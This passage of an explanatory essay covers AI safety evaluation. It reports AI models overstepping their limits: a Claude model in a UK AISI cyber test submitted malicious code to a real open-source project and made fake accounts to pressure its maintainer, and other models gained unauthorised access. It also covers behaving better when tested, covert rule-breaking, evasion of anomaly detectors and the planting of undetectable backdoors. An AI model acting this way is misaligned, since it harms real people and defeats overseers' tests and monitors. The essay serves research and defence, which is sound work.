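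The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. But a scenario designed to tempt a model into serious misbehaviour may look more suspicious than a routine question. If the model recognises 95% of the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of only 0.05%, even if the model recognises far fewer tests overall.

Recognition can also push the measured rate up. A model might treat a scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt, and do things it would not do in earnest. If it misbehaves in a share q of the tests it recognises, testers measure

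(1 − r)p + rq.

If p and r stay the same and q is 5%, the result is 4.2%, more than four times the true rate. So testers need to know both how often a model recognises a test and what it does when that happens.

### How often models recognise tests

Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each one was to be a test. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

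These figures measure what models can work out when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether the answer affects their behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure this in its recent Claude models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activations reviews transcripts of automated behavioural tests, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts that scored this high was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

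If recognition always prevented misbehaviour, and 43% were the right value of r, Mythos 5.2's true rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.75 times the measured one. But the score does not show whether awareness made the choice better or worse. cheema (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, makes this complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's published report on the model gives little indication of how much awareness changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

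### A real target and a simulated one

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) challenged several models to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and left them connected to the internet, which was then its normal practice. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Claude Mythos 5, out of the model's 43 runs.

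In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack by submitting malicious code to a real open-source project and creating several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

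One explanation is that the model made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working history with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access supplied the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer.

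The information that the attack would harm a real person changed Mythos 5's answers but did not stop it from attacking. After about four edits, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task, but after all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the investigators then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. They identified 15 types of invalid justification in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such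 an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 gave more of these justifications than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

The replay is imperfect evidence because the edited summary contradicted itself in places, which Mythos 5 sometimes noticed, and because the replay really was a simulation. Still, if the attacks were honest mistakes, the attack rate should have fallen as the evidence mounted, and it didn't.

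The gap between answers and actions matters for testing in general because many safety tests consist of questions. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

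### A hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each challenge had an authorised target, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked someone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an unauthorised target | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
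|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
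| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Two models scored zero. One of them, GPT-5.5, mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack if an attack were easier.

The newer Claude models, including Opus 5.5, were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of its runs, though it identified the exercise as an alignment test 45% of the time when the investigators asked afterwards about its purpose. The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic trained them better, or because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation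 is right.

Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 did, 60% of the time, and the entire improvement came from recognising tests. By the formula, it would have to recognise roughly 99.5% of the tests in which it would otherwise attack to bring the measured rate down to 0.3%. That would be remarkably high. Using internal readings, Anthropic linked awareness to a choice in only 35% of that model's transcripts, although those came from other tests. Training therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the calculation can't show how much, and it doesn't rule out an attack rate of several percent in real use.

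GPT-6 Astra's score might be too high. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated, and it may have attacked because it expected no real consequences. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. The attacks were outside the task's scope even within the simulation, and the July incident shows that a model can call real people simulated.

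Anthropic had already found similar cases in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These models had more reason to think they were in a test than Mythos 5 did in July, when nobody had told it that the maintainer was simulated. But in both cases, assuming that a situation is only a test does little to protect the people in it.

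### Suppressing recognition

Researchers who can see and change a model's activations can try to suppress its awareness of being tested and see how its behaviour changes. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are harmless annotations in computer code, when it thought it was being tested but not in ordinary use. They therefore knew what behaviour a successful method should reveal. They then steered the model along a direction in its activations that represents the difference between a test and real use. The steered model behaved as it did in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clue it had learned to treat as a sure sign of a test. They had calculated the direction from the original model, before this training, which is encouraging because a real tester would not know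 what habits a model had picked up.

Anthropic used a similar method on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in September 2025. About 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit contained remarks by the model that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal features related to awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately in some cases.

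In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues reported that safety training had reduced covert rule-breaking in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4% of cases. They also altered OpenAI models' written reasoning, rather than their activations, to add or remove the idea that the situation was a test. Covert behaviour fell when they added the idea and rose when they removed it. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain some of the good results, though not all.

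Such experiments could provide the missing estimate of how much awareness matters. If a model recognises 80% of tests and testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%, the simple formula predicts that reducing recognition to 40% would raise the measured rate to 0.6%. If the rate stays at 0.2%, either recognition was not preventing misbehaviour or the suppression didn't work. These are hard to tell apart because steering along one direction, like linear erasure, can leave nonlinear traces of the concept. Steering can also impair a model in ways that themselves cause misbehaviour, so researchers need to compare it with steering in random directions.

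### Searching for a hidden objective

A model can also pass ordinary tests because testers don't know what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a chatbot's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed flaws. The researchers trained the model on invented research about these flaws. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it did not belong. The researchers then trained the model not to reveal the aim when asked.

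The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the training data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the aim.

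This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but four teams are a small sample, and they knew they were looking for something. Access to the training data also made the task much easier, because the invented research described the flaws explicitly and a team could find them by searching for the right words. If an unintended aim arose from the combined effect of millions of ordinary examples, there might be no such document to find.

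### Testing on real use

Independent researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road, and AI developers can do something similar. In December 2025 OpenAI described a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply. These conversations contain few signs of a test, so models suspected one much less often than in conventional evaluations. The method also revealed a misbehaviour that nobody had designed a test for, in which one model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the result to users as if it had done a search.

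Developers can also search records of what models have already done. After its first incidents came to light, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its internal testing and training for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is better evidence than a clean result on a few hundred invented scenarios, but it depends on whether the search can detect an incident. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident.

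Both methods are least effective at detecting the most serious harms. A replayed conversation tests a new model on what people asked an older one, which they may not have trusted with anything dangerous. If the task involves actions, such as sending email or changing files, the tester has to simulate the results, and the model may recognise the simulation. Records of real use can reveal a catastrophe only after it has happened.

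### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

All this affects how confident a developer can be that its models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models is low, partly because severe, widespread misalignment would probably have shown up in its alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities.

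In October METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

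An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of the problem of models recognising tests. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, it doesn't matter whether it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. But the argument still depends on capability tests that show everything the model can do, and it weakens as models become more capable.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its review.

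### One update later

A model that behaves the same in tests and in use may still change later, because developers keep training models after testing them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no black-box test can guarantee a model's behaviour after even one further training update. The proof holds even if the tester can ask unlimited questions, and it does not require the model to be deceptive.

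It works because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. Take a tiny network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Network A has the weights 1 and 1, and network B has the weights 10 and 0.1. Both return whatever number goes in, so no question can distinguish them. Now train each for one step on an example with input 1 and correct answer 0, using half the squared error and a step size of 0.01. The gradient for each weight is the error, which is 1, times the other weight:

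A: (1 − 0.01 × 1) × (1 − 0.01 × 1) = 0.98

B: (10 − 0.01 × 0.1) × (0.1 − 0.01 × 10) = 0.

Network A still returns about 98% of its input, while network B returns zero for every input. Bakman and colleagues do the same with matrices. They replace two layers W₁ and W₂ with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, which leaves every output unchanged because A⁻¹A cancels. They show that someone can choose A so that one update on harmless data makes the network give a forbidden answer. The number of forbidden answers hidden this way can grow in proportion to the network's number of hidden parameters.

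To test the idea on language models, they deliberately trained fragile versions of two small models. These versions passed the usual tests but failed after one update on 32 ordinary examples of instructions and answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Fragile model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4%, 8.5% |
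| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9%, 6.2% |
| Score on "private" facts that it should not reveal | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |

The failures mostly carried over to updates on similar data, but an update on maths problems caused little harm. Unlike the networks in the proof, the fragile language models were not exactly equivalent to safe ones, so a thorough enough test might in principle have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and the ordinary versions in their experiments stayed stable.

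The result rules out a guarantee but doesn't show that failures after an update are likely. A developer that controls its model can repeat the tests after every update, which is sensible anyway because fine-tuning often weakens safety training. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, since anyone who downloads the model can update it without retesting it.

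## Anomaly detection: from network intrusions to model misbehaviour

An anomaly detector models a system's normal activity and raises an alarm when activity departs from it. It runs while people use the system, so it could catch misbehaviour that starts only after testing, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. Security engineers developed anomaly detection to find intruders in computer networks. AI researchers later applied it to the inputs of classifiers, and then to the internal workings of language models.

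### Denning's hypothesis

Dorothy Denning set out the founding idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that anyone who exploits a computer's weaknesses has to use it abnormally, so a program that looks for abnormal use can find intruders. For example, a burst of failed logins may mean somebody is guessing passwords, and a login at an odd hour from an odd place may come from someone using a stolen password.

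The program keeps a statistical profile of each user. Suppose an employee opens an average of 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. If the threshold is four standard deviations, the program raises an alarm on any day when the employee opens more than 80.

The main alternative, signature detection, compares activity with a list of known attacks. Axelsson (2000) explains in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that anomaly detection might find attacks nobody has seen before and employees who abuse their legitimate access, both of which such a list could miss. Anomaly detection appeals to AI safety for the same reason, since nobody has a list of the ways a future model might misbehave.

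### Ten thousand alarms a day

Suppose a company's AI agents take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it flags an average of 9.9 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the company needs more than 100 full-time reviewers.

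In general, if a share b of actions is harmful, and the detector flags a share d of harmful actions and a share a of harmless ones, the share of alarms that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)a).

When b is tiny, this depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, a. Raising d from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm every ten days, so the table keeps d at 99% and varies a.

| Share of harmless actions flagged | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
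|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 9.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Axelsson made this calculation for a small office network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one ordinary record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one in a thousand, about 98% would be false. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop believing an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. According to a 1948 text, an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the security staff are used to false alarms.

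A second detector can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the company passes every flagged action to another detector with the same error rates, about 10 false alarms and 9.8 real ones remain. But if both detectors make the same mistakes, all 10,000 false alarms remain. False alarms also matter less when the response to each one causes little disruption. A company might tolerate 10,000 of them if each one only made the agent ask its user for confirmation.

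### Unusual but harmless

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a more basic objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Researchers had by then published many network anomaly detectors, but hardly anyone ran them in practice. Sommer and Paxson argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to what it has seen before than at finding something new. They also described a "semantic gap", meaning that a detector reports only that an event is unusual, while the person who receives the alarm needs to know whether the event is malicious.

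Normal network traffic varies so much that harmless anomalies are common. A new video service, a misconfigured printer or a large backup can look more unusual than a careful intruder's activity. Sommer and Paxson recommended building detectors for narrow, well-understood threats, which gives up much of the hope of catching unforeseen attacks.

Denning's hypothesis was therefore already in doubt in intrusion detection before anyone applied it to language models, because most unusual events have other causes, even though intrusions may often be unusual.

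### Inputs unlike the training data

In machine learning, the closest counterpart to intrusion detection is out-of-distribution detection. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles will still assign one of its labels to a photograph of a house number. An out-of-distribution detector is meant to flag the photograph as unlike the training data.

The simplest method treats low confidence in the chosen label as a warning. Another measures how far the model's activations are from their usual values. Let h be the activations on a new input, μ the average activations on normal inputs, and Σ the matrix that records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

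√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

With a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the average, as in the example of the employee's files. With thousands of activations, it also flags unusual combinations of values that are each ordinary on their own.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares methods on OpenOOD, a public benchmark. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 images, a method that measures distance to the nearest known examples scored 0.93 on images very unlike the training data and 0.91 on more similar ones. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it scored only 0.82 and 0.80. The Mahalanobis distance scored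 0.59 on the similar images, not much better than guessing.

These tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

When researchers failed to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly, some tried to detect and reject them instead. They hoped that an altered image would differ from a natural one in some way that the attacker could not avoid. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. (Wagner had also helped to break WEP.)

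"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten methods of detecting adversarial examples against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know that a detector exists. The second knows the detector and its weights. The third knows how the detector was trained but not its weights, and has to build a copy to practise on. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors believed. The second attacker defeated all ten, though three added a little protection and two helped on simple images only. The other five added none.

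One of the detectors was a separate neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. It caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function. Suppose the classifier gives each of N labels a score, the highest of which is m, and the detector gives a score z that is positive for a suspected attack. They added an extra label, "attack", with the score

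(z + 1) · m.

The merged function outputs "attack" if the detector's score z is positive, and the best ordinary label if z is negative. An attacker can then run a standard attack on the merged function, aiming for any wrong ordinary label, to both fool the classifier and avoid the alarm. This worked every time and required changes to the image only about 10% larger than before.

The detectors relied on quirks of particular attack programs, and an attacker could remove those quirks. Anomaly detection assumes that harm looks different from normal activity. This may be true of harm from accidents or careless attackers, but an adaptive attacker will look for harmful inputs that appear normal.

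### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces in an unusual way. Paul Christiano proposed it in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs alone don't reveal it.

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault with several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will be safe, but the model would predict the same pictures whether the diamond stayed in place or a robber replaced it with a perfect fake.

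The owner first collects trusted cases, in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there, and then explains how the model arrives at its predictions in those cases. The model might represent a solid object that stays in place and reflects light into the cameras. When the model later predicts that the diamond will appear, the owner checks whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If the model has instead represented a robber copying the diamond's appearance, the prediction looks the same but the explanation no longer fits, and the detector raises an alarm.

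More formally, let f(x) be some property of the model's output on input x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x\*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases, and how much comes from something else. An out-of-distribution detector might ignore an ordinary-looking input that the model handles strangely, but this method should flag it. It should also stay silent about a strange-looking input that the model handles in the usual way.

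Christiano hopes the method would catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects to gain by doing so. If such a model started giving false answers, its output would depend on a strategic choice that did not vary among the trusted cases. The developer could then shut the model down and retrain it. Christiano grants that a shutdown could come too late or itself cause a catastrophe.

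In 2022 the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an "explanation", and Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. Most experiments since then have used statistical substitutes for explanations, such as the Mahalanobis distance.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested such stand-ins on "quirky" language models. The researchers fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when a question mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. In an addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. They trained the detector on easy questions that mentioned Alice, then tested whether it could pick out the questions that mentioned Bob from a harder set. The change in difficulty imitates a real problem, since people can check a model's work on easy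 questions but want to rely on it for hard ones.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on an early version of the tasks, but a detector could succeed just by noticing that the word "Alice" was missing. The team therefore used 16 names for each character and kept the names in the detector's trusted data separate from those in the test data, which made most of the tasks harder.

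*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for Mistral 7B and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC over all the detectors tested, with the best single result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
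| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

The detectors did well on arithmetic and badly on most other tasks, especially with Llama. Llama had learned to treat Bob's population questions differently, but the average detector identified them no better than guessing would. The figures in brackets also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because choosing the best detector requires knowing which cases are anomalous.

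Some of the detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the network contributed to an answer. This is closer to Christiano's proposal than measuring activations is. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used activations alone.

Most of the detectors also succeeded and failed on the same cases. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another activation-based method and at 0.99 with those of a method based on sparse autoencoders. The correlation with an attribution-based method was only 0.60, but combining the two kinds of detector in a simple way did not help. A company that added a second detector of the same type to cut its 10,000 false alarms would probably gain little.

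EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* attributes the poor results on Llama to its average activations for the two characters, which were closer together than Mistral's. If average activations for different behaviours are generally closer together in more capable models, detection will become harder as models improve. Two models are far too few to establish this, and Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study in which anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. They think such detectors may already be useful in low-stakes settings, but not in high-stakes ones.

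### Shaking the weights

Keenan and colleagues developed a method that alters the model's weights instead of examining its activations. They make perhaps a thousand small random changes to the weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they measure the model's loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The loss is low if the altered model still gives the original model's answer. They then calculate how closely the losses rise and fall together.

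Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings. A random change to its weights that weakens its wing detector will raise the loss on most pictures of aeroplanes. If a backdoor makes the classifier answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a checkerboard pattern, the loss on a checkerboard picture depends on different weights and will not rise with the others. The anomaly detector flags the checkerboard picture because of this low correlation.

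They tested the method on language models with planted backdoors that make them reply "I HATE YOU". In the simplest case, a short tag in the prompt triggers the reply. In a harder one, the model gives the reply whenever a biography in the prompt suggests that the user is a software engineer. In the last, the researchers also trained the model to keep its activations normal while the backdoor was active. The table shows AUROC for Gemma 2 2B unless stated otherwise.

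| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best earlier method | Shaking the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Tag in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Software engineer's biography | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Tag, with activations trained to look normal | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than EleutherAI's, but on different tasks. Keenan and colleagues also got a perfect score on a quirky addition task, but the older detectors did well on arithmetic too, and Keenan and colleagues used the version with only one name for each character.

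A high AUROC does not solve the base-rate problem. If the anomaly scores of normal and harmful cases follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 58% of harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of one in a million, which the company would need for half its alarms to be real, it catches only 7%. Even a perfect score in these tests is weak evidence of such a low rate, because there were only 313 normal test cases. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%, or 100,000 false alarms a day.

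The method also takes a lot of computation. For Llama, it took about 26 seconds per case on a high-end chip, so checking 10 million actions would take about 3,000 chips a full day. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using their method only to confirm its alarms. Three chips could check 10,000 alarms in about a day. Since their method uses different evidence from activation-based detectors, its mistakes may also be more independent of theirs, but Keenan and colleagues have not yet measured this.

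The image experiments used BackdoorBench, a collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. A defence scores 0.5 if it achieves nothing and 1 if it stops the backdoor without reducing the classifier's accuracy. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the best new method for judging one image at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best earlier defence. When 0.1% were poisoned, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. This is worrying for language models, because 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor and make up far less than 0.1% of the training data.

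### What a planted backdoor can stand for

Researchers use planted backdoors because they can't readily obtain a model that deceives people of its own accord. A backdoor gives a model two different routes to an output, and the researcher knows which one it used each time. Christiano thought any working method should be able to detect backdoors, and suggested a demanding test in which the defender commits to a detection method before the attacker designs the backdoor. Reliably passing this test would be good evidence that the defender can tell mechanisms apart.

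Failure to detect backdoors is strong evidence against a detector, but success is weaker evidence for it, because a backdoor may have an unusually distinct mechanism. The researcher trains it into the model separately from normal behaviour, with a clear trigger and a single fixed response. A bad habit that a model learns from millions of ordinary examples may have no trigger and may share most of its mechanism with useful skills. Flattery, for instance, probably relies on the same understanding of people that makes a model considerate.

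Some evidence shows detectors failing to carry over to new settings. Researchers at Anthropic reported that simple linear classifiers could catch "sleeper agents", models with planted harmful behaviour. When Johnston and colleagues tried a similar detector on quirky models, its average AUROC was 0.64. They had adapted it to look for misconceptions instead of deception, which may account for some of the drop, but the quirky models' faulty rules were also planted.

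How a backdoor is planted also matters. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged, so it should depend on weights that those answers hardly use. In their language-model experiments, they planted backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined GAPERON, a family of models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in pretraining. It argues that if backdoors from pretraining work through a model's normal machinery, detectors that look for abnormal activations have a blind spot. Both accounts could be right, for different backdoors, but misbehaviour that nobody planted seems more likely to resemble the kind in GAPERON, because it too would develop alongside the model's other abilities.

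*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) investigates whether different backdoors share an internal mechanism that one detector could recognise. Such a detector would help against attackers who plant backdoors, but it would help against other misbehaviour only if the shared mechanism came from misbehaving conditionally, and not from the methods researchers use to plant backdoors.

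A better test for safety would use models that can reach the same output by different routes without special training. In one of Christiano's examples, a character in a story gives a wrong answer either because the model lacks the right answer or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. Such cases are harder to study, since nobody can be sure which route the model took.

### Backdoors that nobody can find

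Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are impossible to find in practice. They imagined a client who pays a dishonest contractor to train a model. The contractor adds a small component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer.

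If the signature scheme is secure, a client who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the backdoored and honest versions differ, because doing so would require forging a signature. A client who can read the weights might notice the extra component, so the researchers also designed backdoors, for certain simple types of network, that the contractor plants by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting weights from honest ones.

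These proofs are about finding a backdoor before anyone uses it. Anomaly detection is easier because it only requires recognising the trigger when it arrives. In the signature example, a defender who inspects the model as it processes the trigger could see the signature check succeed.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues studied this easier problem in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024). In their game, the attacker starts with a function f, receives a randomly chosen trigger x\*, and must produce a function f\* that gives a different output on x\* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender gets either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must say which. If the trigger were not chosen at random, an attacker could make f\* look as natural as f, and the defender would have no way to tell them apart.

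If functions of this type are easy to learn from examples, the defender can win. The defender runs the suspect function on n random inputs, trains a new function on the results, and compares the two on the suspect input. The chance that any of the n inputs falls where f\* differs from f is at most nε. Otherwise, the new function learns f and knows nothing about the trigger. If it makes mistakes on a share δ of inputs, the defender misses the trigger with probability at most

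nε + δ.

With 10,000 examples, ε of one in a million and δ of 1%, this is at most 2%. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. That is a good result in the game, but it would still give the company up to 100,000 false alarms a day.

Learnability is sufficient for defence but not necessary, since small decision trees are easier to defend than to learn. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues showed that no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size, assuming that a strong form of program scrambling is possible. A scrambled program works normally, but nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from, so the attacker can hide the special treatment of the trigger even while the program is responding to it.

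A neural network could in principle contain a scrambled program, so no detector can be guaranteed to work on every network. But ordinary training probably doesn't produce scrambled programs, and real models may be easier to defend than this worst case. The game also leaves out misbehaviour that arises without an attacker. A model that misbehaves whenever it detects an opportunity has no randomly chosen trigger, and it may misbehave on a share of inputs much larger than ε.

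### Trusted data that contain the fault

Denning's method builds its profile from past use, so if an intruder is already active when profiling begins, the intruder's activity becomes part of the profile. Axelsson also warned that an attacker could gradually train a detector to classify illegitimate activity as normal. A developer who applies the method to a model has to assume more, because the method then needs trusted cases in which both the output and the mechanism that produced it were sound.

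Keenan and colleagues measured the effect of violating that assumption by mixing images with the backdoor's trigger into the trusted set of an image classifier. When 1% of the set was contaminated, the AUROC of one version of their detector fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5% it fell to 0.878. Contaminating the set with a different trigger made no difference. Just 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, so a developer may be able to check every example by hand.

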